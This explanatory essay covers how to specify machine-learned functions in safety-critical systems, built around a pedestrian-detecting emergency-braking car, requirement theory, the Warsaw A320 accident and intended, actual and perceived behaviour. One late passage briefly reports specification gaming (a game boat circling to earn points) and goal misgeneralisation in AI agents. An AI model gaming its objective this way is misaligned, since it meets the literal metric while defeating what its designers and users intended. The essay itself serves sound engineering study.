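# Specifying machine-learned functions in safety-critical systems

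## What a specification does, and what changes when a function is learned

A specification states what a product has to do, precisely enough that one person can build it and another can judge the result. In safety-critical engineering, where a failure can injure or kill, it also links the harm that people want to avoid to the behaviour of the parts that could cause it. Machine learning weakens that link. To make a function that finds pedestrians in camera images, engineers take many images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and adjust a neural network until its output matches the marks. Nobody writes down in full what a pedestrian looks like, so what the engineers intend, what the network does and what people believe it does can differ without anyone noticing.

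### Requirement, specification and environment

The basic vocabulary comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which developers build, from the environment in which it will work. A requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment. An environment assertion E is a condition that holds there anyway, whatever the machine does. Many engineers call it an environment assumption, which is the safer name, since it can turn out false. A specification S describes how the machine behaves at its boundary, and mentions only events and states that machine and environment share, such as a sensor reading or a command to a motor. The three belong together in one line:

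E, S ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means "entails". If the environment is as E describes and the machine behaves as S specifies, R follows without any further assumptions about the environment.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) derives a specification for the gate of a zoo. The owner requires that nobody enter without paying. The computer controlling the gate cannot sense an entry, but it can sense a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. The owner's requirement is therefore not yet a specification. The engineer has to add two facts about the gate, that a visitor must push the barrier before entering and that nobody can push a locked barrier, and can then replace the requirement about entering with rules for locking and unlocking. Jackson and Zave compare this to refining a program, because the engineer removes each mention of something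 the machine cannot sense or control and justifies each removal by a property of the environment. A programmer can implement the resulting specification without knowing anything about zoos. According to Jackson, it breaks down into statements of two forms: whenever condition c holds, cause event e within time t; and whenever c holds, do not permit e.

Safety engineers begin a specification with the harm a system could cause. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, adopts the international definitions of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the usual order of work. Engineers identify hazards, assess the risk of each, devise safeguards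 and write these down as safety requirements before they design and build the system. They then verify and validate it, and monitor it in service.

Verification checks whether the engineers built the system correctly, and validation checks whether they built the right system. The draft textbook chapter *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) splits each into two checks. Verification covers whether the program satisfies the specification S, and whether S, given the environment properties E, is enough to meet the requirements R. Validation covers whether the engineers found all the relevant requirements, and whether they found all the relevant properties of the environment. A computer could in principle carry out the verification checks if everything were worded precisely enough, but validation always takes judgement, because people can disagree about what is true of the world and what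 they want from it.

### How intent gets lost on the way to code

Ashmore's 2019 blog post *The importance of intent* discusses the aviation rule that thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow a landing aircraft, should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground. A programmer cannot code "on the ground" directly. A designer might put a switch that closes under weight on each of the two main landing-gear legs, and treat the aircraft as on the ground when both switches close. But the rule must also hold in failure conditions, such as when one switch is damaged, so the designer also accepts a single closed switch if the wheel on that leg is turning fast enough. The rule must hold in all weathers too. In a crosswind, an aircraft may land banked, with its weight on one leg, and on a wet runway, a wheel may slide on the water without turning. If both happen at once,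 neither version of the test is met, even though the aircraft is on the ground.

Something close to this happened at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. According to the official accident report, which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed, the reversers of the Airbus A320 could deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed. The crew banked the aircraft against the crosswind, and the right leg touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left leg touched down nine seconds and some 750 metres later. Until then the reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. The aircraft ran off the end in heavy rain and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. The investigators gave the crew's decisions as the cause (the crew had landed fast, with too much tailwind, when they could still have gone around) and said that the design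 of the braking systems affected what the crew could do. They also found that the aircraft was serviceable and that nothing in the lock had broken.

Easterbrook puts a simplified version of the case into Jackson's terms, with wheel sensors in place of the leg switches:

- R1: reverse thrust is enabled only when the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S1: reverse thrust is enabled if and only if the wheel sensors are pulsing.
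- D1: the sensors pulse if and only if the wheels are turning.
- D2: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

He locates the error in D2, because the wheels of an aircraft moving on a wet runway may not turn. That is right, but the requirements are also incomplete. Read strictly, R1 only forbids reverse thrust when the aircraft is not on the runway, so reversers that stay shut on a wet runway do not violate it. Deriving R1 requires only the half of D2 which states that turning wheels mean the aircraft is on the runway, and that half still holds in rain. The missing requirement is that pilots get reverse thrust promptly after landing. The system could have passed verification against R1, and the fault would have come up only during validation, when somebody asked whether the list of requirements was complete.

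Written specifications were therefore incomplete long before machine learning. The IET treats any safety specification as a proxy for human intent. Its example is the seemingly complete rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red light, which does not cover a broken signal or a police officer waving the driver through. Conventional engineering still has the advantage that engineers can trace observed behaviour back to a requirement, even when the specification is incomplete. At Warsaw, investigators could trace the closed reversers to the condition that both landing gear legs be compressed.

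### A pedestrian detector for emergency braking

An example is a car with automatic emergency braking, which brakes for a pedestrian when the driver has not. The design and all figures for it are illustrative. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes autonomous systems as a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. In this car, the camera senses, the detector and tracker build up a picture of the road, the system uses that picture to decide whether to brake, and the brakes act.

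| Part | How engineers make it | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Conventional hardware | Light from the road ahead | 20 images a second |
| Detector | Trained neural network | One image | A box around each pedestrian, with a score from 0 to 1; boxes scoring below 0.5 drop out |
| Tracker | Conventional program | Boxes from successive images | A position, speed and path for each pedestrian, after three consecutive boxes |
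| Braking decision | Conventional program | The paths and the car's own speed | A command for full braking, or none |
| Driver | (a person) | The road, and a warning tone | Steering, braking, or an override with the accelerator |

The car's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work, covers urban roads at car speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, in daylight or under street lighting, in dry weather or rain. It excludes snow, dense fog and motorways. However, McDermid and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that autonomous systems always stay within their intended domain. The National Academies add that if a learned component has to recognise fog, its errors become errors in determining whether the system is inside its domain.

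The two main hazards are that the car keeps moving towards a pedestrian without braking, and that it brakes hard when no pedestrian is there and another vehicle is close behind. For the first, the requirement R is that the car does not hit a pedestrian if braking in time would have prevented it. The assumptions E include that the brakes can slow the car at a certain rate on wet asphalt and that a pedestrian ahead appears in the image. For the braking decision, the specification S is easy to write in Jackson's first form: whenever a tracked path meets the car's own path within a stated time, command full braking within a tenth of a second.

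The same form fails for the detector at the condition c. "A pedestrian is in view" describes the environment, but the network receives only an array of brightness and colour values from it, and nobody knows how to write the condition in terms of those values. The National Academies raise the same difficulty for a car in an image. This difficulty is also why people use machine learning for such tasks. According to Ashmore, one advantage of machine learning is that it works where developers can collect examples of the desired behaviour but cannot describe it precisely.

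### What stands in for the missing text

The developers have training examples, labels, a loss function and a test metric instead of a written condition. Each serves as part of the specification, usually without anyone having documented it as such.

Training examples show the range of situations and give the right answer at particular points in it, but they leave open the answers between and beyond those points. The National Academies conclude that a specification made of data will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the smoothness assumption that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. This is hard to ensure for some learning methods. Examples also leave out the reasons for an answer. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. Similarly, a pedestrian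 detector could come to rely on zebra crossings if most of the pedestrians in its training images stood on one.

The labels define "pedestrian" for the learned function. Annotators draw a box around each person and assign it a class, so the instructions they follow may be the closest thing the project has to a written definition. If an annotator misses someone, the function is trained to treat that person as background. The labels also don't record urgency, so a person on the far pavement gets the same kind of box as one two metres in front of the bumper.

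The loss function is the quantity that training makes small, and it carries the relative cost of errors. In its plainest form it is an average over N examples:

L = (1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f the network and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose each example is one labelled pedestrian, with a penalty of 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and that 500 of 100,000 examples show wheelchair users after dark. Missing all 500 adds only 0.005 to L, so training may well produce a network that misses them all if it does slightly better on daytime walkers. The formula does not account for harm unless somebody adds it. The National Academies recommend cost-sensitive learning, in which errors weigh more in scenarios where they do more damage. That helps, but someone has to choose the weights, and that choice is a safety decision even if the weights are set in a training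 script among dozens of other settings.

A learned function is accepted or rejected on its score on a test metric. Designers commonly set an accuracy target by extrapolating how accuracy grows with the amount of data, and the National Academies describe the target as a trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design. A simple metric does not measure how the errors are distributed. For example, two detectors get the same test score if each misses 10 per cent of labelled pedestrians, counted image by image. The first misses pedestrians in scattered single images, so the tracker still soon gets the three boxes in a row that it needs. The second misses the same one pedestrian in ten in every image from first sight to impact. The miss rate, which is the share of encounters in which the detector fails to report a pedestrian in time for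 the system to act, is close to zero for the first detector and 10 per cent for the second.

Much of the older discipline still applies when a function is learned. Engineers still need to write down the requirement, the environment assumptions and the hazards, and the IET advises against deriving the user's need from whatever data happen to be available. The National Academies propose also writing down part of the detector's own specification, by stating how much training data each scenario needs and along which dimensions the data must vary. Ashmore suggests listing cases by thinking about intent, then asking how the training data represent each case and how verification addresses it. He concedes that some data are difficult or even unethical to obtain. For example, it would be unethical to send a child running in front of a moving car to fill a gap in a training set.

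The detector has no written S from which to deduce R, so engineers can only estimate from a sample how often the network gives the right answer, and trust that the sample resembles conditions on the road.

### Malfunction and inadequacy

Jackson distinguishes accidents that result from programming errors, such as those of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, from accidents in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification but the result is not what anyone intended. The Warsaw accident is largely of the second kind. Car engineers use the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) when dealing with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken.

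The pedestrian detector can malfunction like any other device, for example when a cable works loose or a memory fault corrupts the network's stored weights. Engineers have long had remedies for such faults, such as self-tests, watchdog timers and duplicate hardware. Now suppose that a pedestrian crosses at dusk behind a large umbrella, and the network gives the figure a score of 0.3. The detector outputs no box, and the car does not brake. The camera, the computer and the program have all worked as designed. A self-test finds no fault, and a second computer running the same network on the same image also misses the pedestrian.

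Engineers do not all classify such a miss the same way. McDermid and colleagues treat misclassifications and missed objects as part of managing hazardous failures, alongside classical component faults. However it is classified, inadequacy deserves more of the specifier's attention than malfunction does, because it is part of normal operation. The National Academies find that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture the world incompletely and partly because the method is statistical, and they expect no learned perception system ever to be perfect. A repair shop can replace a loose cable, but in the umbrella case the makers can gather more data and retrain, narrow the operational design domain, or design the tracker, the brakes and the driver's role so that the car can tolerate some misses. To choose among these options, they need to know how many misses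 the rest of the system can tolerate, which they cannot find in any training set.

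## Intended, actual and perceived behaviour, and how they come apart

Saying that the detector missed the pedestrian under the umbrella compares its actual behaviour (what it did) with its intended behaviour (what its makers wanted it to do). The makers may never have written the intended behaviour down. To explain why the fault was still there when the car went on sale, we also need the perceived behaviour, which is what some group of people believed the detector would do. The group matters because engineers, assessors and drivers can believe different things about the same detector.

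### Symbols, concepts and referents

The safety manager, the annotators and the test engineers on the braking project all talk about "pedestrians", but they may have different people in mind. Ogden and Richards explained how this can happen with the semiotic triangle in *The Meaning of Meaning* (1923). Its corners are a symbol, such as the word "pedestrian"; a concept, which is the idea a person connects with the word; and the referents, which are the things in the world that fit that idea. The word is connected to its referents only through a person's concept. Two people can therefore use the same word for years and not notice that their concepts differ until they encounter something that fits only one of them.

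Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Congruent Interpretation of Traffic Rules for Automated Driving*, a paper from a workshop volume that Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer edited, gave the triangle a formal version while translating German traffic rules into logic. A semiotic triangle is a triple

T = (S, R, C)

where S is a set of symbols, R is a set of referents, and C is a function that assigns each symbol s a subset C(s) of R. Referents need not be objects, and can also be whole traffic scenes. Two triangles that share at least one symbol are congruent if

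C₁(s) = C₂(s) for every s in both S₁ and S₂.

Their example is the word "vehicle". A lawyer may think that a vehicle need not have wheels, while an engineer trains the car's perception on a data set containing only wheeled vehicles, and the car then misbehaves near rail vehicles. Trams do have wheels, so the example works better if the data set contains only road vehicles:

C_law("vehicle") = {car, lorry, bus, tram}

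C_data("vehicle") = {car, lorry, bus}

Only one of the two sets includes the tram, so the triangles are not congruent, even though the lawyer and the engineer would agree about every picture in the data set. Checking the labels against the engineer's definition would not reveal the mismatch, because the annotators followed that definition. Westhofen and colleagues imagine the team discovering the mismatch in testing, when the car keeps too little distance from rail vehicles. The team can then trace the fault to the definition, provided that it recorded which definition the annotators used.

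They do not expect perfect congruence for traffic rules and would settle for a one-way implication, where a legal expert would judge a scene lawful whenever the system does. For the pedestrian detector, each direction guards against a different hazard. The detector must report a pedestrian in every scene where it should, or the car may drive at one, and in no other scenes, or the car may brake for nobody. A designer who cannot achieve both can at least decide which matters more.

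Requirements engineers, programmers, test designers and certification authorities all work between the lawyer and the finished car. Each has a semiotic triangle, and a concept can shift at every handover. Westhofen and colleagues propose defining words by simpler words. If two parties agree on what a basic set of symbols refers to, and build all their other terms from it by the same definitions, they agree on those terms too. They then agree on "distance to the preceding vehicle" if they agree on "distance", "preceding" and "vehicle". The definitions have to stop somewhere, and Westhofen and colleagues stopped at terms, such as "vehicle", that they assumed a car's perception could recognise. They concede that this assumption needs a justification. For a learned function, justifying it is the hardest part, because nobody can define "pedestrian" for the network in simpler terms that it already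 has in common with people.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which is mainly about language models, suggests, without having measured it, that careful inspection would probably reveal a difference even where a human concept and a machine concept seem to coincide. Formal congruence requires only that both pick out the same scenes, so a network that recognises pedestrians by the shape of their legs could still be congruent with a human observer. But because their methods differ, they are likely to disagree about a scene nobody has tried, such as a person in a floor-length coat.

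In this notation, the three behaviours are three versions of C. Let R be the set of all scenes the car can meet, and let s be the output "pedestrian ahead". Then C_I(s) is the set of scenes in which the makers want that output, C_A(s) is the set in which the detector gives it, and C_P(s) is the set in which the engineers believe the detector gives it. C_P(s) depends on what the engineers believe about the detector, not on whether they would see a pedestrian in the scene. An engineer may be sure that the figure under the umbrella is a pedestrian and still be wrong about whether the detector reports it.

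### Related schemes

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, adapt the semiotic triangle to a car's sensors. Their perception triangle links a concept, the real-world scenes that contain instances of it, and the sensory data. The concept determines which scenes count as containing an instance. Perception works in the opposite direction, with a sensor turning the scene into data and an algorithm turning the data into an instance of the concept. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. An annotator who draws a box around everyone in the image, including people on the far pavement, is labelling a different set of people, unless "road" includes the pavement.

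They then draw the triangle twice. During development, a limited collection of scenes stands in for the concept, people label the recordings, and training produces a model. In operation, the model meets other scenes, perhaps through a camera that is slightly out of alignment. From this pair of triangles they derive seven sources of uncertainty, which they number:

- F1: people understand the concept differently.
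- F2: the development scenes leave gaps.
- F3: the scene itself hides the person, through distance or an obstacle.
- F4: the sensor captures too little.
- F5: annotators disagree or make mistakes.
- F6: nobody knows exactly what the model has learned.
- F7: operation differs from training.

The scheme's contribution is this list of places where a fault can enter, but it comes from a position paper that leaves most of the measuring to later work. The list does not include people's beliefs about the detector. "Perceptual uncertainty" here means the car's limited information about the road.

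Stellet and colleagues distinguish required, specified and implemented behaviour. Their scheme adds the specification as something that can differ from both the required and the implemented behaviour. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) apply the scheme to neural networks in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*. They argue that specified behaviour differs from required behaviour because developers can describe the operational design domain only in part. Implemented behaviour differs from required behaviour because the data, the loss function and the network's architecture do not determine a single function. Two networks can perform equally well on their loss functions and fail in completely different situations. Testing does not fully close these gaps because the test data are incomplete in the same way.

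Researchers in AI safety use other names for a similar division. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses Ortega and Maini's (2018) distinction between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what the designer implemented. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) also describes the revealed specification, which is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use. For a robot that moves a mug, the ideal specification is to move it promptly without breaking anything. The design specification might be a formula that penalises slowness and putting the mug in the wrong place, and the revealed specification is whatever the robot then does. Here too, the loss function counts as part of the specification. The word "revealed" can be misleading, because a detector also has an actual behaviour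 in scenes that nobody has observed yet.

Rudner and Toner's three levels don't include what engineers believe a system does, though one of their examples involves a mistaken belief of this kind. Amazon developed a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and the engineers discovered this only after several months. The ideal and design specifications had differed from the start, and during those months the engineers were also wrong about how the tool behaved.

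| Scheme | What people want | What they write or code | What the system does | What people believe it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westhofen and colleagues | The legal expert's reading of a rule | The symbols of the rule | The system's reading of the rule | No separate item |
| Czarnecki and Salay | The concept and the scenes it covers | A specification of the concept and the required performance | The trained model in operation | No separate item |
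| Stellet and colleagues | Required behaviour | Specified behaviour | Implemented behaviour | No separate item |
| Ortega and Maini | Ideal specification | Design specification | Revealed specification | No separate item |

### The written specification as a fourth item

A triangle of intended, actual and perceived behaviour has a place for belief but none for the written specification. The specification does not belong at any of the corners. Each behaviour gives an answer for a scene, whereas a document consists of sentences and yields an answer only when somebody reads it. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes communication as a chain:

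M → X → Y → M̂

M is the meaning the sender wants to convey, X the signal sent, Y the signal that arrives, and M̂ the meaning the receiver reconstructs. The sender and receiver share no fixed codebook, so the receiver has to infer the meaning from context and expectation. In the braking project, M is what the safety manager wants the detector to report, and X is the labelling guide. Y is what reaches the annotators, which may be last month's version of the guide or a summary on a slide. M̂ is what an annotator thinks Y requires. The network learns from the boxes that annotators draw, so it learns their interpretation of the guide, which may differ from what the safety manager meant.

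Suppose the manager wants the detector to report a person climbing out of a parked car, because that person may step into the lane next. A network that does not report the person departs from the intended behaviour, but engineers have to check the annotation guide to know what to fix. If the guide excludes anyone who is still partly inside a vehicle, the network complies with it, and the fault calls for a new guide and new labels. If the guide requires a box around the person, the network violates it, and the fault calls for more examples or a different model. ISO's (2022) standard on the safety of the intended functionality similarly distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from performance insufficiencies.

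The guide may also omit people climbing out of cars. Habli, Lawton and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" in autonomous systems, where the normal conditions for completely specifying the intended functionality are missing.

The IET divides a safety specification into what the user needs and how the system will behave, and says that the two should ideally be equivalent. For a learned function, engineers can write down the need before training, but they can describe the behaviour in detail only after testing the trained network. That description records perceived behaviour, which may differ from the actual behaviour. A folder labelled "detector specification" may contain both needs and descriptions of behaviour, so an assessor should check which of the two each sentence states.

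### Four patterns for a yes/no output

In each scene, a detector either reports a pedestrian in time for the car to act or does not. This applies separately to its intended, actual and perceived behaviour, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. All three behaviours agree in two of these, and exactly one differs from the other two in the remaining six. Ignoring which answer was yes, there are four patterns: all three agree, or only the intended, only the actual or only the perceived behaviour differs. An output with more possible values, such as the position of a box, allows a fifth pattern, in which all three differ from one another.

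Hazard analysis still needs the eight combinations, because a missed pedestrian and a false report lead to different hazards.

The table shows how the patterns apply to an illustrative set of 1,000 scenes. For each scene, the people responsible for the car agree on the intended output, and the engineers write down the output they expect before they see the actual one.

| Pattern | Scenes | Illustrative case | Typical mistake at design time |
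|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 970 | The detector reports an adult crossing in daylight, as everyone wanted and expected | None that shows |
| Only actual differs | 18 | The detector ignores a person under an umbrella at dusk; everyone wanted and expected a report | The training images and the test images have the same gap |
| Only perceived differs | 8 | The detector rightly ignores a poster of a person on a bus shelter; the engineers expect a false report | Nobody updated the description of the detector after retraining |
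| Only intended differs | 4 | The detector ignores a person climbing out of a parked car, as the engineers expect; the safety manager wanted a report | The engineers wrote the labelling guide without asking the safety manager |

For only the actual behaviour to differ, the training and test images must have the same gap. If only the training images had it, the test would show the misses to the engineers. A shared gap easily occurs when both sets come from the same recordings. Abrecht and colleagues warn that almost identical images from one sequence can end up in both sets, which makes the test result unreliable.

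When only the perceived behaviour differs, the detector's output is correct, but the false belief can still cause harm. Engineers who expect the detector to mistake posters for pedestrians may raise the score threshold near bus shelters, and the detector may then miss people waiting for a bus. Such a belief can be left over from before the detector was retrained, or it can come from incorrect test labels. If an annotator has mistakenly labelled a poster as a pedestrian, the test counts it as an error when the detector correctly ignores the poster, and the engineers believe the resulting score.

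Engineers have difficulty noticing cases where only the intended behaviour differs, because the detector does what they expect. Czarnecki and Salay would look for such differences in the concept (their F1) through expert review or by measuring how often labellers disagree. Measuring disagreement will not reveal this mistake, since the labellers may all follow the same guide faithfully. An expert review can find it if the safety manager takes part.

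The intended behaviour can also change after release. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many data sets contain no electric scooters, and that a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If the makers later decide that these riders need their own class, the detector becomes wrong in scenes where it used to be right, even though the network hasn't changed.

### What the thousand scenes show

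The counts in the table give three rates of disagreement:

- Actual and intended behaviour differ in 18 + 4 = 22 scenes.
- Actual and perceived behaviour differ in 18 + 8 = 26 scenes.
- Perceived and intended behaviour differ in 8 + 4 = 12 scenes.

The function is wrong in 22 scenes. Its engineers correctly predict its output in just 4 of them, and they recognise those outputs as errors only if somebody tells them what the safety manager wanted.

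Suppose somebody does, and then asks the engineers to list all the scenes in which they expect the detector to be wrong. They list 12, but the detector gets 8 of those right. Their estimate of the error rate is 1.2 per cent, when the true figure for this set is 2.2 per cent. The estimate is too low by a little less than half, but the engineers have found fewer than one in five of the real errors. The 8 imaginary errors partly offset the 18 missed ones in the total. Comparing the estimated error rate with the measured one is therefore a poor check of what the engineers know, and they need to compare the two lists scene by scene.

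A team that has kept only the three rates can still recover the patterns, as long as all the rates come from the same scenes and the output is yes or no. Each scene in which one behaviour stands alone counts towards two of the three disagreements. The number of scenes in which only the actual behaviour differs is therefore

(22 + 26 − 12) / 2 = 18

and the same calculation, with the subtracted rate changed, gives the 8 and the 4.

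It would be wrong to cite the 22 errors in a safety argument as a miss rate of 2.2 per cent. Some of the errors may be false reports rather than misses. The miss rate is also a share of encounters with pedestrians, and some of the 1,000 scenes contain no pedestrians.

The patterns also depend on when the engineers state their beliefs. Suppose they look at all 1,000 outputs and correct their beliefs. The 8 scenes with posters and the like join the 970 in which all three behaviours agree, making 978. The 18 hidden errors become known errors, so actual and perceived behaviour now agree and only the intended behaviour differs. That pattern now has 22 scenes instead of 4, although the network has not changed. Before the engineers looked, the pattern indicated a labelling guide that did not match the manager's wishes. Afterwards, most of its scenes are known defects, and somebody has to decide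 whether to repair or accept them.

### Whether the triangle explains failures

The same pattern can come from a bad guide or a known defect, so a pattern alone cannot establish a cause. In the umbrella scene, too, the actual behaviour could differ from the intended behaviour for several reasons, each with its own remedy. The training images may have included too few umbrellas (F2), the umbrella may have hidden too much of the person (F3), the camera may be too noisy at dusk (F4), or annotators may have skipped half-hidden figures (F5).

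To find the cause, the engineers have to change one thing and see whether the network still misses the pedestrian. They could add umbrella images and retrain, correct the old labels, or record the same scene with a better camera. One retraining run is weak evidence, though, because equally good networks can fail in different places, and the new network might detect the pedestrian with the umbrella by luck. The engineers would have to train several networks with the extra images and several without, and compare how often each group misses the pedestrian.

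Two kinds of failure in AI agents both appear on the triangle as a gap between intended and actual behaviour, but they have different origins. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner give the example of a boat in a racing game that earned points by circling in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, instead of finishing the race. DeepMind (2022) describes goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal even though the specification used in training was correct. Telling the two apart requires the written objective, which is another reason to keep it as a separate item.

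*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that a difference between the written objective and the intention is not enough to establish a defect with consequences, since an omission may never matter for the task and the environment. A labelling guide that does not mention skiers is incomplete, but this will hardly matter in a car whose operational design domain excludes snow. According to the same analysis, investigators have to trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or the interaction between them.

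The triangle can help to explain why a fault lasts. The 18 hidden errors survived until release because the engineers expected correct answers in those scenes and had no reason to check them. A scheme without perceived behaviour cannot express this. The triangle also rules out some remedies. If only the perceived behaviour differs, retraining the network does not correct the engineers' misunderstanding and may break something that works.

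The four patterns apply only if the people responsible have one definite answer for each scene. Westhofen and colleagues assume something similar about legal experts, and admit that this is a simplification. If the safety manager wants the detector to report the person climbing out of the car and the product manager does not, there are two intended behaviours, and the detector can match only one of them. If neither manager has ever thought about such a person, there may be no intended answer at all. The engineers should count such scenes separately from the four patterns.

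## Why the specification stays incomplete and ambiguous

The braking project can cover the person climbing out of a parked car by adding a line to the labelling guide, but the next scene nobody thought of will need another line. Whether the team can ever finish the specification depends on what a complete one would have to contain.

Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, define completeness for a function F that turns an input I into an output. A specification is a pair of conditions, *pre* and *post*, and F satisfies it if

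for every I: if I satisfies *pre*, then I and F(I) together satisfy *post*.

The specification is complete if it allows exactly one output for each input that satisfies *pre*, and partial if it allows several outputs for some of these inputs. Safety does not require completeness in this sense. A guide that accepts a box two pixels too far to the left is partial but harmless. If a guide omits people climbing out of cars, it is also partial, because it allows both a box and no box, but here somebody may get hurt if the box is missing. The team needs a specification that settles the output for every scene where it matters, which is difficult for several reasons.

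### More images than anyone can list

A small colour image, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, and with 8 bits each of them can take 256 values. The number of possible images is therefore

256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507.

Most of these look like static, and no camera on a road would ever record them, but leaving them out still leaves a vast number of images. Each number in a single photograph of a pedestrian can be kept or changed by one step, which gives 2^150,528, or about 10^45,313, versions that look the same to a person.

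A table of required outputs could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A general rule can still specify the output for a very large number of inputs. For example, one line of arithmetic gives the correct sum for all of the roughly 3 × 10^38 possible pairs of 64-bit numbers. Engineers lack such a rule for recognizing pedestrians. Because a specification can use a rule to cover any number of cases, Salay and Czarnecki do not accept a training set as a substitute for a specification. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, do treat data as the specification of a learned component, but two networks with the same test score can still behave differently on inputs between the examples.

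### People in the requirement, pixels in the input

Salay and Czarnecki try to write such a rule. If an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing, then it is very likely a pedestrian. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since it leaves out a person in a wheelchair. In logic, they write it as

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

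where ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The formula looks exact, but a programmer who has to code Leg(l) for an array of pixels is no better off than one who has to code "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem: the formula defines one concept that nobody can fully specify in terms of others that nobody can fully specify. It also shows how easily meaning gets lost in translation. The formula does not require the object to be standing, and it connects the legs, torso and arms but not the head.

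They also give a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. This condition is numerical, but it refers to the pedestrian's actual height. In a single image, a tall figure far away can cover the same pixels as a short one nearby, so checking the condition requires a distance that the image does not directly contain. Networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions are easier to specify because their inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

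One remedy is a specification language closer to images. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a wire-frame model of the body, as in a Deformable Part Model, which detects body parts in permitted arrangements. People can inspect such a model, but engineers still have to train it partly from examples. Part of the specification is then itself learned, and someone has to check that it is correct.

Another remedy is to substitute a requirement that is easier to specify. Salay and Czarnecki think that engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it conventionally with radar or lidar. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so this requirement is stronger than one to detect pedestrians and can replace it wherever the extra detections do no harm. It is unsuitable for the braking car, which would brake hard for an empty cardboard box even with a lorry close behind.

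### An environment that does not hold still

Rueß and Burton describe an open context as an environment that nobody can specify fully enough to define the desired behaviour for every set of conditions. They cite a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that depended on a combination of four conditions: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. An analyst might well have listed each of these ordinary conditions, but their combinations are harder to cover. If engineers describe scenes by n yes/no features, such as rain, dusk or an umbrella, they get 2ⁿ cells to fill with examples. Thirty features give about a billion cells, and forty give about a trillion. Rueß and Burton call this prohibitively expensive for many contexts, though they mention approximations that reduce the work. They also point out that carmakers who collect driving scenarios worldwide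 have no clear way to tell when they have enough.

A catalogue of features also contains only what somebody has thought of, and the road changes after the catalogue is finished. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) expect new kinds of inner-city transport and changes in how people behave around automated vehicles. If pedestrians learned to rely on cars braking for them, and more of them stepped out at short range, the engineers' original assumption about how people cross the road would become false even though the car had not changed.

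Engineers can respond by restricting the environment in which the system operates. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) groups driving conditions, keeps those in which a particular object detector was reliable, and writes the operational design domain from them. One of the resulting rules prohibits using the detector in clear weather on city streets at night when visibility lies within a certain band. It is useful to have a document that people can read and debate, but the car must then recognise when it leaves the permitted conditions. The domain would also be easier to specify because the product does less. For example, a braking system with this rule would not help drivers on some city streets at night.

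### Ambiguous words, vague words and unwritten judgement

The word "pedestrian" is ambiguous. It can mean a person on foot or anyone on the road who is not in or on a vehicle. A child on a toy scooter may count under only one of these readings, so two annotators who follow the same guide may label the child differently. Once somebody notices the ambiguity, the team can easily fix it by choosing a reading and writing it down.

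Looking harder does not remove vagueness. An annotator can see the exact position of each foot in every image of a cyclist getting off at the kerb, but no further fact would determine in which image the rider becomes a pedestrian. A rule in the annotation guide that the change happens when both feet are on the ground would make the labels consistent. But it would also give two nearly identical images different labels, so some test errors on such images would make no difference to safety. To avoid counting these errors, a team can accept either label for the borderline images.

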